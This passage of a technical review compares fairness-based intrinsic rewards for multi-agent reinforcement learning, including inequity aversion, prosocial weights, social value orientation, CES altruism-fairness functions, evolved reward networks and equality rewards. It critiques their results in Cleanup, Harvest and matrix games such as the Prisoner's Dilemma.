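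The approach fails when agents get rewards from different events. If one agent in Cleanup enjoyed cleaning, the others would assume it was getting no reward for the work and treat it as worse off than it was. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose that an agent could start from its own reward model and correct it by watching others' choices.

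## Other fairness-based rewards: value orientation, mixed preferences and evolved rewards

The methods so far all keep the Fehr–Schmidt comparison and change its inputs. Other researchers have replaced the comparison itself. To see how their rewards differ, suppose an agent can choose between two outcomes. In (6, 2), it gets 6 and the other agent gets 2. In (3, 3), both get 3. The first has the larger total, while the second is equal and gives the other agent 1 more.

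A self-interested agent picks (6, 2). Under the one-shot Fehr–Schmidt function, (6, 2) scores $6 - 4\beta$, so an inequity-averse agent picks (3, 3) only if its $\beta$ is above 0.75. The table gives the scores under each reward, calculated from the formulas explained below. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Reward | What it depends on | (6, 2) | (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion, $\beta = 0.6$ | own reward and gaps | 3.60 | 3 |
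| Prosocial reward, equal weights | both rewards | 4 | 3 |
| Value orientation, 45° target, weight 0.2 per radian | own reward and distance from a target ratio | 5.91 | 3 |
| The same, weight 0.2 per degree | the same | 0.69 | 3 |
| Altruism and fairness, Cleanup settings | both rewards, with extra weight on low ones | 2.85 | 3 |
| Altruism and fairness, Harvest settings | the same | 3.02 | 3 |
| Equality reward | the gap as a share of the total | 0.5 | 1 |

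### Prosocial reward

The simplest alternative counts other agents' rewards as partly one's own. Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer gave agents a weighted sum,

$$u = a\,r_{\text{self}} + (1-a)\,r_{\text{other}},$$

where $a$ is the weight on the agent's own reward. As Wei and colleagues report in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, they proved that this makes a good equilibrium more likely in stag hunts. These are games in which mutual cooperation pays best but cooperating alone pays badly.

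In the example, (6, 2) scores $2 + 4a$, so the agent picks it unless $a$ is below a quarter. The gap between the two rewards has no effect of its own, so with equal weights, (4, 4) and (8, 0) both score 4, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to the other. The sum also needs no reward trace, because another agent's apple adds the same amount whether or not anyone else eats at that moment.

In a commons, a prosocial reward has an advantage over inequity aversion because it ignores gaps between agents' rewards. Agents that strip the orchard at the same speed incur almost no inequity penalty, but a prosocial agent loses reward for every apple the others miss. In Harvest, Mohamed and colleagues trained agents that gave an action more credit when others did well afterwards. These agents collected twice as much as ordinary learners and ate their apples four times later on average. Mohamed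 and colleagues explain that when an agent strips a patch, its critic lowers its estimate of how well the others will do, so that action gets less credit.

The drawback is that nothing stops a few agents from doing all the unpleasant work, as happened with the eaters and cleaners in Cleanup. Escape Room is an even clearer example. With five agents, three have to pull the lever so that the other two can collect 10 each. If two agents are already pulling, a third loses 1 by joining them and raises the average reward of the other four by 5. A bonus of more than 0.2 times that average is therefore enough to make it pull. But in every group that learned to open the door, the same agents pulled the lever at a loss in every episode.

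Mohamed and colleagues tried to spread this burden by keeping a record of everyone's estimated returns that carries over from one episode to the next. An agent that has been ahead gets less credit for further gains. The agents then shared the lever, but the groups earned only about a quarter of the maximum because the agents had no signal for whose turn it was.

Similarly, in Harvest, one agent got almost all the extra apples collected by the most productive group with access to true rewards. The group's Nash welfare was lower than that of ordinary learners.

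### Social value orientation

Psychologists use social value orientation to describe how people divide resources between themselves and others. McKee and colleagues turned it into a reward in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*. They summarise how an agent is doing relative to others by a reward angle,

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right),$$

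where $r_i$ is the agent's own reward and $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the others. The angle is 0° if only the agent earns anything, 45° if it earns the same as the others' average, and 90° if only the others earn. Each agent has a target angle and loses reward for missing it in either direction:

$$u_i = r_i - w\,|\theta_{\text{target}} - \theta|.$$

With a target of 45°, this resembles inequity aversion with equal weights on being ahead and behind. But it measures ratios, so (6, 2) and (60, 20) get the same penalty, while the inequity penalty would be ten times larger for the second.

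The angle for (6, 2) is 18.4°, which misses a 45° target by 26.6°, or 0.46 radians. McKee and colleagues used a weight of 0.2 in their version of Harvest but do not say whether it multiplies degrees or radians. The agent picks (3, 3) if the penalty is calculated in degrees (5.3), but (6, 2) if it is calculated in radians (0.09). Radians are more likely, because an apple is worth only 1 and an agent with a 90° target could lose up to 18 per step in degrees, compared with 0.31 in radians.

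Even in radians, the penalty can add up. McKee and colleagues smooth rewards over time, as Hughes and colleagues do. When nobody earns anything, all traces shrink by the same factor, so their ratio and the angle stay the same. An agent with traces of 6 and 2 would keep losing 0.09 per step, and after about 32 steps it would have lost the 3 units it gained over the equal outcome. Under inequity aversion, the leader can wait for its lead to shrink. With the angle penalty, waiting helps only if another agent earns a reward in the meantime, which should give a leader in Cleanup more reason to clean. The formula is undefined when every trace is zero, as at the start of a Cleanup episode, and McKee and colleagues do not explain how they handle this.

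The name "individualistic" is also misleading for agents with a 0° target. Under the formula, such an agent loses reward whenever others earn anything, so it is closer to a competitive agent. A self-interested agent would have a weight $w$ of zero.

#### Uniform and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode, so agents' partners changed. They used Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In uniform populations, every agent had the same target. In mixed ones, the targets varied around a mean, with a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. They trained four uniform populations for each target and game, and 16 mixed ones for each mean.

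| Population | Target or mean target | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

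Uniform populations of altruists, with a target of 90°, produced a lot but shared it unequally. An altruist avoids the penalty entirely only if others earn something and it earns nothing, but some agents have to eat the apples for there to be any reward. Most agents specialised in supporting the others, while a few did the eating.

Because totals may not show this, McKee and colleagues also compared median returns. The mixed populations had higher medians in both games, with 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. These medians fit the totals in the table only if the totals cover all 30 members of a population rather than the five players in an episode. On that reading, the average agent in the best Cleanup populations earned about 65 per episode.

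McKee and colleagues credit diversity for the improvement. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the table, because they trained no uniform populations at 60° or 75°. The best mixed populations had varied targets, but their average target was also less extreme than the altruists'. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets slightly raised the median in HarvestPatch when the mean target was high, but made no significant difference in Cleanup.

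The comparison is also biased against the 45° populations, because McKee and colleagues chose the weight $w$ by testing only altruists, and a weight that works for a 90° target may be too small for a 45° one. The return of 1 in Cleanup is therefore weak evidence against aiming for equality.

One successful population from each game was studied closely to see how mixed groups cooperate. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets removed more waste and were more likely to leave for the river while they could still see apples. In HarvestPatch, these agents ate fewer of the last apples in a patch and kept further away from other agents. In both populations, then, agents with more generous targets did more of the work of cooperating.

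#### The 2023 follow-up

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, kept the name and the angle but changed the formula:

$$u_i = r_i\cos\theta_{\text{target}} + \bar r_{-i}\sin\theta_{\text{target}}.$$

The 2023 formula is a prosocial reward with the weights written as an angle. At 45°, (6, 2) now scores 5.66 and (3, 3) scores 4.24. An agent prefers the equal outcome only above about 72°, where it values the other agent's reward more than three times as much as its own. A 45° target therefore favors equal payoffs in the 2020 formula, whereas in the 2023 formula it gives both agents' rewards equal weight.

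Mohamed and colleagues also use a linear form. Their value-orientation agents in Cleanup were not penalized for missing a target ratio, which may help explain why the agents collected many apples and shared them unevenly.

Madhushani and colleagues mainly wanted to produce varied training partners, rather than to get groups to cooperate. They trained agents with different targets, then froze them and trained a purely self-interested agent to play against them. They then tested this agent with unfamiliar partners, including ones that always cooperated, always defected or copied its previous move.

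Besides a game modelled on the Prisoner's Dilemma, they used games modelled on the stag hunt and on Chicken, in which the worst outcome occurs if both players defect. The different targets produced different behaviour in all of them. In the stag hunt and Chicken games, the self-interested agent learned to adapt to its partner and coped better with unfamiliar partners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma game, it learned to play the same way whoever its partner was, and did poorly with new ones. This makes sense because defection is the better reply to any fixed choice in that game, whereas in the other two the best reply depends on what the partner does.

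### Altruism and fairness in one formula

A prosocial reward gives agents a reason to help but allows extreme inequality, and inequity aversion does roughly the reverse. Wei and colleagues combine the two motives in a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, which economists have long used to describe trade-offs between goods:

$$u = \left(a\,r_{\text{self}}^{\rho} + (1-a)\,r_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

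The selfishness coefficient $a$ is again the weight on the agent's own reward. The fairness coefficient $\rho$ is at most 1 and determines how much a low reward for one agent lowers the combined reward.

An agent ignores inequality when $\rho = 1$, because the exponents disappear and the formula becomes the weighted sum. Wei and colleagues mistakenly give this value as $\rho = 0$. The formula is undefined at 0, but as $\rho$ approaches 0 it approaches $r_{\text{self}}^{a}\,r_{\text{other}}^{1-a}$, which is zero if either agent gets nothing. As $\rho$ falls towards minus infinity, only the lower of the two rewards counts.

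With $a = 0.3$, the value Wei and colleagues chose for both games, (3, 3) always scores 3, while the score of (6, 2) depends on $\rho$.

| $\rho$ | Score of (6, 2) |
|---|---|
| 1 (indifferent to inequality) | 3.20 |
| 0.6 (their choice for Harvest) | 3.02 |
| 0.2 (their choice for Cleanup) | 2.85 |
| approaching 0 | 2.78 |
| −1 | 2.50 |
| towards minus infinity | 2 |

The mistake affects only the description. In their experiments, Wei and colleagues correctly start at $\rho = 1$ and lower it to strengthen the preference for fairness. If 0 meant indifference, their values of 0.2 and 0.6 would be hard to explain.

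The formula also does not favor an equal split unless $a$ is one half or $\rho$ is extremely low. With the Cleanup settings, an agent dividing a fixed total would give the other agent almost three times as much as it kept. An agent with 2 against the other's 6 scores that outcome at 4.42 and prefers it to 3 each. Under inequity aversion, the same outcome scores $2 - 4\alpha$, which is always worse than 3. This fits Wei and colleagues' remark that their agents tend not to punish free-riders, which they list as a limitation. When both agents have these preferences, each wants the other to have more, and the result can be fairly even.

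#### Future returns in place of past rewards

Wei and colleagues compare agents' future rewards. For each step of an episode, they add up the discounted rewards each agent received afterwards, put these returns into the formula, and use the result instead of the agent's own return to update its policy. The critic learns to predict the same quantity.

This removes the trace and its smoothing parameter. It also gives a cleaner credit for apples it will eat later, which Mohamed and colleagues tried to do with their look-ahead. But the method ignores past rewards. If one agent has cleaned for 500 steps while another ate, and both will earn the same from then on, the formula treats them as equal and gives the eater no reason to take over the cleaning.

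Fines can make returns negative, which the formula cannot handle. Wei and colleagues therefore apply it separately to gains and losses, then subtract one result from the other.

#### Results in Cleanup and Harvest

The paper appeared in 2026 but is formatted for a conference held in May 2022, so the experiments are probably several years old. Most of them use only two agents.

In the harder version of Cleanup, half of all attempts to fire the cleaning beam failed. The next table compares four kinds of agent pair, with ten runs for each kind. An agent counts as a cleaner if it cleans at least 50 times in an average episode. Evenness is 1 if both agents clean equally often and 0 if one does all the cleaning.

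| Pair's reward | Return per step, hard version | Evenness of cleaning, hard version | Runs with two cleaners, hard version | Runs with two cleaners, normal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.74 | 9 | 6 |
| Average of both agents' rewards | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.22 | 2 | 3 |

The altruism-and-fairness pairs earned more than twice as much as the inequity-averse ones. They cleaned about as often as the pairs that learned from the average reward, but cleaning was more effective when two agents shared it. The averaging pairs' reward is the same formula with $a = 0.5$ and $\rho = 1$, so the improvement over them must come from the stronger concern for the other agent, the preference for fairness, or both.

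The comparison with inequity aversion is less reliable. Wei and colleagues searched for good values of $a$ and $\rho$ but did not report the inequity weights. They also describe the inequity-averse agents as comparing rewards from the previous time step. If the code did this without traces, the agents could hardly tell an equal division from a monopoly, for the reason given earlier.

The reported spread is also questionable. The standard deviation for the inequity-averse pairs is 0.60, about four times their mean of 0.14. The 0.60 may be a misprint for 0.06. If it is correct, one very bad run could explain it. For example, one run at about −1.7 and nine at about 0.34 would give the same mean and standard deviation, and those nine would have done better than the new method.

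In Harvest, the altruism-and-fairness pair earned 0.72 per step and still had apples at the end of the episode. The pair with the average reward earned 0.58. Both figures come from single runs, as does the 0.43 mentioned earlier for the inequity-averse pair.

Wei and colleagues varied the two coefficients separately. In Cleanup, lowering $a$ made agents clean more, until at very low values the rewards and the work became very unequal. Lowering $\rho$ barely changed total cleaning but divided it and the apples more evenly. In Harvest, pairs of agents stopped destroying the orchard when $a$ was low enough. With five agents and $a = 0.3$, lowering $\rho$ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference, and even −10 helped only partly. So altruism seems to produce the cooperation in these experiments, while fairness affects who does the work. This is plausible for Harvest, where even self-interested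 agents are nearly equal.

### Evolved reward networks

A designer who uses any of these formulas has to choose it in advance, and Wang and colleagues objected to hand-made rewards for that reason. They let a process of selection find the reward. An agent's intrinsic reward comes from a small neural network with two hidden units:

$$u_i = v_1\max(0,\,W_1\cdot f_i + b_1) + v_2\max(0,\,W_2\cdot f_i + b_2).$$

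The list $f_i$ contains one number for every agent, starting with agent $i$'s own. These numbers are reward traces in the backward-looking version and the critics' estimates of future extrinsic reward in the forward-looking version. The weights $v$, $W$ and $b$ stay fixed while the agents learn. Between rounds of learning, selection updates the weights by copying successful networks with small random changes.

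#### Individual and shared networks

The outcome depends on whose returns are used to select agents. Wang and colleagues first gave each of 50 agents its own reward network and selected agents by their individual returns. If a network makes its agent clean the river, that agent earns less than the free-riders around it, so selection tends to eliminate the network. With randomly chosen partners, these agents did no better in Cleanup than agents without reward networks, whose groups earned about 0. In Harvest, their groups collected only moderately more than the 400 apples that groups without networks collected.

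The alternative was to keep reward networks in a separate population. In each episode, five agents with different policies shared one reward network. Policies were still selected by individual return, but reward networks were selected by the group's total return. A network could no longer succeed by leading its agents to exploit players with more generous networks, because everyone in the group had the same one.

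Groups with shared reward networks and traces of past rewards did about as well as Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents in both games. Agents with individual reward networks could do as well only if Wang and colleagues matched cooperative agents with each other. In Cleanup, the researchers based this matching on how much each agent had cleaned in the previous episode. Matching did not help agents without a reward network, so agents needed both a social reward and protection from exploitation.

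The penalty for being ahead needs the same protection in Cleanup.

#### Past and predicted rewards

Shared networks that used predicted rewards beat agents without reward networks, but they were less stable and generally did worse than those that used past rewards. In Harvest they also led to more fines and less equality. Wang and colleagues argue that this is because predictions are useless until the critics have learned to make them, whereas traces of past rewards are accurate from the start.

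Wei and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using the rewards agents actually received later. Wang and colleagues also mention a version in which one agent's learning could adjust the other agents' critics. It performed very well, but they did not pursue it because it amounts to training the agents centrally.

#### Do the evolved weights resemble inequity aversion?

The weights that Wang and colleagues report for $W$ cast doubt on their claim that $v_1$ and $v_2$ roughly correspond to a combination of the two inequity weights. To detect that it is ahead, a network has to subtract other agents' traces from its own, which requires weights of different signs in $W$. In the evolved networks, these weights tended to be positive. Each hidden unit therefore added up everybody's recent rewards, and who is ahead cannot be determined from that sum.

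In Cleanup, one of the two final weights was close to zero. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a network that simply rewards an agent when other agents receive rewards, which is a prosocial reward. If such a network counted everybody equally, it would favour (6, 2) over (3, 3), because its total is larger.

In Harvest, $v_1$ and $v_2$ were both large and had opposite signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents needed a more complex reward to stop others from over-harvesting. If the weights in $W$ are positive, a network like this can make the intrinsic reward rise with the group's recent income up to a point and then fall. The reward could be higher for (3, 3) than for (6, 2), but only because 6 apples deplete the orchard less than 8, and it might be just as high for (5, 1). Such a reward would be sensible for a commons because it discourages fast harvesting even when all agents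 eat equally fast, which inequity aversion cannot do.

This interpretation rests on the general pattern of the weights' signs, since Wang and colleagues do not give exact values in the text. Still, selection for group return apparently produced a different reward for each game, and neither looks much like the Fehr–Schmidt function.

### Equality as a moral reward

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, went furthest in isolating fairness. Their equality agents ignore the game's reward and learn only from

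$$u = 1 - \frac{|r_{\text{self}} - r_{\text{other}}|}{r_{\text{self}} + r_{\text{other}}}.$$

The outcome (6, 2) scores 0.5. Both (3, 3) and (1, 1) score 1, because the formula measures how equal the rewards are, regardless of their size.

Pairs of agents played three repeated two-choice games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stag hunt and the Volunteer's Dilemma, another name for Chicken. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds, and each agent could see only the two choices from the previous round. Each agent kept a table of estimated values for each choice in every situation and updated it after each round.

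Tennant and colleagues compared the equality agents with self-interested ones and with agents that had other moral rewards:

- Utilitarian agents received the sum of both payoffs.
- Norm-following agents lost 5 for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated.
- Kind agents received 5 for cooperating, whatever the partner did.

These three kinds always cooperated in all three games. They did well when paired with each other, but self-interested agents exploited them every time in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The equality agents avoided exploitation by defecting against self-interested partners, but half of the runs that paired them with each other ended in mutual defection.

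This follows from the game's payoffs. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. The equality formula turns these payoffs into the following rewards.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | 0.4 |
| **Defect** | 0.4 | 1 |

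An equality agent gets the highest possible reward whenever both players do the same thing, so the dilemma disappears and the agent has no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The same is true in the other two games, where pairs of equality agents defected together in 40 and 48 per cent of runs. The Fehr–Schmidt function avoids this problem because it keeps the agent's own payoff, so mutual cooperation is still worth 3 and mutual defection 2.

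In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equality agents also exploited always-cooperating partners in 15 to 20 per cent of runs, even though cooperating would have raised their own reward from 0.4 to 1. Tennant and colleagues found that these agents had not finished learning, and that longer training corrected the mistake. Longer training probably would not end mutual defection between two equality agents, because neither can gain by changing.

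Partly because they learned slowly, the equality agents achieved less equality than the other three kinds of moral agent, even though equality was all they were rewarded for. Agents rewarded for kindness or for the total payoff reached equal outcomes as a by-product of cooperating.

Tennant and colleagues also tried an agent that gave equal weight to equality and kindness, each scaled between 0 and 1. Against a defector, this agent gets 0.7 for cooperating and 0.5 for defecting, so it cooperates and is exploited, like a purely kind agent. The agents became more defensive only when equality had a very high weight.

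These results come from agents in fixed pairs, which cannot avoid each other. A later paper, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), let agents with different moral rewards choose their partners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It found that certain types of moral agent could steer self-interested ones towards cooperation.

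## Whether the remedy is fitted to the games used to test it

Wang and colleagues (2018) objected that "hand-crafted approaches", including the inequity penalties, run against a trend towards learning algorithms that generalise better, and that "optimal weightings cannot necessarily be anticipated for all environments". In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) criticised "hand-crafted rewards specific to the environment" and rewards that require agents to see what others earn. In their review of earlier work, they applied only the second criticism to inequity aversion.

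Hughes and colleagues had already conceded part of this by calling the method's success "task-conditional". Two of them, Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo, also co-authored both critical papers.

The charge that inequity aversion is fitted to Cleanup and Harvest combines four claims, some better supported than others: that the researchers tuned the weights on the same games they reported results on, that each game needed a different penalty, that the games have features that suit the method, and that the agents played only with partners they had trained with.

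### Weights chosen on the reported games

The claim about tuning is true. Hughes and colleagues chose the published weights through a sweep, and they do not report testing the same pair unchanged on any other dilemma. They also do not give the weights for their three button games.

If an experiment is meant to test whether inequity aversion can produce cooperation in Cleanup, researchers can reasonably search for weights that do so and then confirm the result with new training runs. The search cannot show that the same weights will work in other games.

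Rival methods have the same problem, often worse. For five agents, the evolved network of Wang and colleagues has 14 adjustable parameters, whereas inequity aversion has two weights and a smoothing parameter. Selection fitted those 14 parameters to the group's return, which is also the paper's main score. The two games produced different networks, and the paper reports no test of whether a network evolved in one game works in the other.

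The agents in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* get an intrinsic reward for matching how helpful a self-interested agent is. The researchers tuned the strength of this reward separately for each game. One version also uses a hand-written measure of helpfulness, which inequity aversion does not need. This measure counts the waste an agent removes in Cleanup and the apples growing near each one it eats in Harvest.

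Jaques and colleagues reward an agent for changing what others do. Each agent compares what another agent is likely to do next with what that other agent would likely have done if the first had acted differently. The agents therefore don't need to see each other's rewards, but Jaques and colleagues report results from the best of the settings they tried and acknowledge that the method may need tuning for each task.

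### A different penalty for each game

The introduction to the 2018 paper presents both penalties as general solutions to social dilemmas. In the experiments, the penalty for being ahead worked well only in Cleanup, and the penalty for being behind worked only in Harvest. The reasons for this difference appear after the results, in the discussion and the appendix.

Hughes and colleagues generalise the split into a rule that the penalty for being ahead suits public goods dilemmas and the penalty for being behind suits commons dilemmas. But they tested only one game of each kind, so any other difference between Cleanup and Harvest could explain the results equally well. For example, agents in Cleanup start with no apples and have to leave the orchard to cooperate.

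This rule was found after the fact but could still be right, and it makes predictions about other games. It holds in Escape Room, a kind of public goods dilemma, where Mohamed and colleagues got full cooperation using only the penalty for being ahead. The rule for commons dilemmas has less support, because their inequity-averse groups did much worse than ordinary learners in Harvest.

The appendix gives a more precise version. The penalty for being ahead should work if several agents first learn to cooperate, and the penalty for being behind should work if agents first learn to defect. Researchers could check this in a new game by watching ordinary learners early in training.

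However, it is not obvious what designers should look for. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* describes how self-interested agents in Harvest do well near the start of training, then deplete the orchard sooner as they get better at collecting apples. Their early behaviour is cooperative if judged by its effect on the orchard. But Hughes and colleagues count Harvest as a game in which agents first learn to defect, presumably because the agents are learning to collect apples as fast as they can. Designers cannot use the rule to choose a penalty until it specifies which description counts.

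### What the games provide

The penalty for being behind works through the fining beam, which takes away an unusually large amount for what its user gives up. An agent in Harvest gives up 1 unit of reward to take 50 from another, whereas people in Fehr and Gächter's experiment paid 1 to take away about 5.

The reward formula shows what would change with a weaker beam. Suppose again that a rival is 4 apples ahead of four agents who are level with one another, and one of the four, with $\alpha = 5$, fires. That agent loses 1 by firing, so a fine of 5 brings the rival exactly level with it. A fine of 5 therefore reduces the firing agent's penalty at that step by as much as a fine of 50 would.

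After a fine of 5, the rival is ahead again as soon as it eats another apple, whereas a fine of 50 keeps it behind for about 40 steps. With the smaller fine, a self-interested rival also loses the value of only 5 apples, so it would take ten hits to impose the same loss as a fine of 50. The agent would still have a reason to fire, but the rival would have much less reason to change its behaviour.

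A weaker beam would also waste less of the group's reward and give an inequity-averse target less reason to retaliate, so it might even improve collective return. In Harvest, Hughes and colleagues show that the penalty for being behind can work when punishing takes far less reward from the punisher than from the target. They do not vary the fine, so we don't know how large that difference has to be.

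This criticism does not apply to the penalty for being ahead, which produced cooperation in Cleanup without relying on fines, and in Escape Room, where agents cannot punish each other.

Both penalties can fail when agents earn different amounts for the same behaviour or cannot see what others earn.

### The case for the formula

The formula itself could not have been fitted to these games, because Fehr and Schmidt published it in 1999, before the games existed, to explain experiments with people. Someone who only wanted agents to clean a river would more likely have rewarded cleaning.

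The weights have less independent support, since an $\alpha$ of 5 is far above the range found in people. Hughes and colleagues also had to add the reward traces, although any game in which agents earn rewards at different times needs something similar.

Hughes and colleagues use one formula in both games but do not show that any single kind of agent succeeds in both. They report no results for groups whose members had both penalties at full strength. Such agents might do worse, because a high $\alpha$ can discourage a cleaner from growing apples for richer agents.

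A better argument for generality is that the method requires very little knowledge of the game. Hughes and colleagues point out that they do not have to train cooperators and defectors in advance or model how other agents behave. They argue that this makes the method easier to use in complex games with many agents.

*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* describes an alternative that does need this preparation, Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich's version of tit-for-tat. Researchers first train one policy to maximise the group's return and another to maximise an individual's. The agent then simulates the game to judge whether its partner's last action was cooperative, and switches between the two policies in response. According to the paper, this method solves the two-player game Coins perfectly, but the paper's own agents did not.

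But in Cleanup, maximising the group's return requires some agents to clean while others eat, so there is no single cooperative policy to train. The simulation also requires an accurate model of the game. Inequity-averse agents need only a running record of everyone's rewards, so the method is easy to try in a new game, though it may still fail there.

### How inequity aversion fares as a baseline

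Other teams often compare their own methods with inequity aversion. If they don't tune its weights, a poor score is weak evidence that their own method is better, but it can still show whether the published weights work in a new setting.

*Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi, 2023) used the 2018 weights without retuning them. The table compares its results with those of Mohamed and colleagues, who tuned the weights for each game, and of Wei and colleagues, who do not say how they chose theirs. Returns are comparable only within a row.

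| Study | Game | Inequity-averse agents | Ordinary learners | Weights tuned for the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi | Cleanup, 5 agents | 432 | 484 | no |
| Same | Harvest, 4 agents | 495 | 622 | no |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Cleanup, 5 agents | 964 | 248 | yes |
| Same | Harvest, 7 agents | −1,935 | 211 | yes |
| Wei and colleagues | Harder Cleanup, 2 agents, per step | 0.14 | 0.12 | not stated |
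| Same | Harvest, 2 agents, per step | 0.43 | 0.49 | not stated |

The only large improvement in the table comes from tuned weights in Cleanup. The method still performed poorly in Harvest after tuning, although one very bad run probably accounts for most of the negative average there.

#### The environmental-impact comparison

Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi used the public re-implementation of the games. In Cleanup they trained 15 groups per method with PPO and averaged the results of 13, apparently after dropping the best and worst. In Harvest they trained five groups per method with A3C. The inequity-averse groups earned 11 per cent less than ordinary learners in Cleanup and 20 per cent less in Harvest. Each run took between 10 and 28 days, which may explain why the researchers did not optimise the settings.

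The Harvest figure is from agents penalized for being ahead, a penalty Hughes and colleagues had already found to be weak in that game. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi also trained agents with $\alpha = 5$ in Harvest, but left those agents out of their table of results.

In Cleanup, the ordinary learners earned 484, while groups without a reward network earned about 0 in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. The re-implementation, the learning algorithm or both seem to have made the dilemma much easier, so a social preference had less to fix.

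The baseline may also have lacked reward traces. The paper writes the baseline's formula using rewards at the current step and lists traces as a change for the new method, though it credits the idea to Hughes and colleagues. If the baseline compared rewards only at single steps, a $\beta$ of 0.05 would have lowered the value of each apple by at most 5 per cent and given agents no reason to clean. The wording may just be loose, and one would have to check the code to find out.

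The new method, which earned 663 in Cleanup, keeps the inequity penalties but changes how agents compare traces. An agent first multiplies each neighbour's trace by an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how much that neighbour changed the agent's surroundings. The agent therefore loses more reward for being ahead of a neighbour who did little than for being ahead of one who cleaned the river.

This scaling also makes the penalty stronger overall, so the same $\beta$ can produce a larger penalty in the new method than in the baseline. Suppose two agents both have a trace of 2. Under the original formula, the gap is zero, but if one agent multiplies the other's trace by 0.5, it counts as 1 ahead and loses reward. Some of the 54 per cent improvement over inequity aversion may come from the larger penalty alone. Raising $\beta$ in the baseline would have tested this.

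#### Small maps and an unequal optimum

The published $\beta$ of 0.05 also did poorly in the two-agent Cleanup experiments of Yang and colleagues (2020). The paper shows the results as learning curves from five runs and gives no final scores.

The same weight has a smaller effect in the 50-step episodes because the game often ends before a lead has faded. If apples are spread evenly over the episode, a lead of one apple incurs a penalty of about 0.59 on average, compared with 0.84 in a long game.

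The smaller group has the opposite effect. When the other agent eats an apple, the leader's penalty now falls by about 0.59, compared with 0.21 in a long game with five agents. This gives the leader more reason to help its partner, so a weak penalty is probably not the main explanation for the low returns.

How the experiment scores success may matter more. In Yang and colleagues' most productive groups, one agent cleaned while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. An inequity-averse agent loses reward for being that far ahead. If two such agents share the apples and the cleaning, they may earn less in total because they spend time walking between the river and the orchard. A low collective return can therefore reflect either a preference for equality or a failure to cooperate.

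#### Scores taken from the 2018 paper

Jaques and colleagues state that their agents earned more than the previous best results, which they give as 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest and attribute to Hughes and colleagues. These figures are useful because the text of Hughes and colleagues' 2018 paper contains no final scores. But the main text of Jaques and colleagues' paper does not describe training new inequity-averse agents, so differences in network design or tuning could account for some of the improvement.

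Wang and colleagues also plot the 2018 result as a fixed line, without retraining the agents. The reciprocity paper compares its method only with self-interested agents. None of these papers adds independent evidence about how well inequity aversion works.

### Unfamiliar partners and new games

Agents that learn together can come to depend on one another's habits. Hughes and colleagues criticize a shared group reward for this problem, which they describe as "overfitting to the outcomes of their co-players". But they report no test of inequity-averse agents with partners from outside their training group, and neither do Yang and colleagues or Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi.

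Experiments with other methods suggest that such a test could change the conclusion. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* describes a self-interested agent that had learned to clean in Cleanup alongside four reciprocating partners. When several copies of this agent played together and continued learning, cleaning and returns fell quickly. In Harvest, the self-interested agents policed by one envious agent may likewise cooperate only while another agent is there to fine them.

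Yang and colleagues tested one of their apple collectors with scripted partners. One partner cleaned successfully, and another fired the cleaning beam but missed the waste. At several points during training, the collector gave more reward for successful cleaning than for misses. After 40,000 episodes it also rewarded misses and no longer distinguished them from successful cleaning, probably because its usual partner had stopped missing.

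An inequity penalty can be calculated for any partner whose rewards are known, but the policy an agent learns under that penalty may not suit every partner. Madhushani and colleagues tested agents with unfamiliar partners, but their agents had no inequity penalty.

There is also little evidence on fixed weights, since none of the studies above chooses one pair of weights and then tests it in a range of new games. The untuned baselines come closest, but they were tested only on versions of Cleanup and Harvest. Mohamed and colleagues tested a wider range of games but retuned the weights each time and ended up with very different values. A single raw weight is therefore unlikely to suit every game, even if the formula does.

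None of these studies trains a language model on an inequity-averse reward either. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment, in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, but with different utility functions. They calculated the best choices under each function in simple economic games, then fine-tuned a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o for each on examples of the reasoning and the choices. One function included only the model's own payoff, while the other also included what would happen if everyone acted as the model did.

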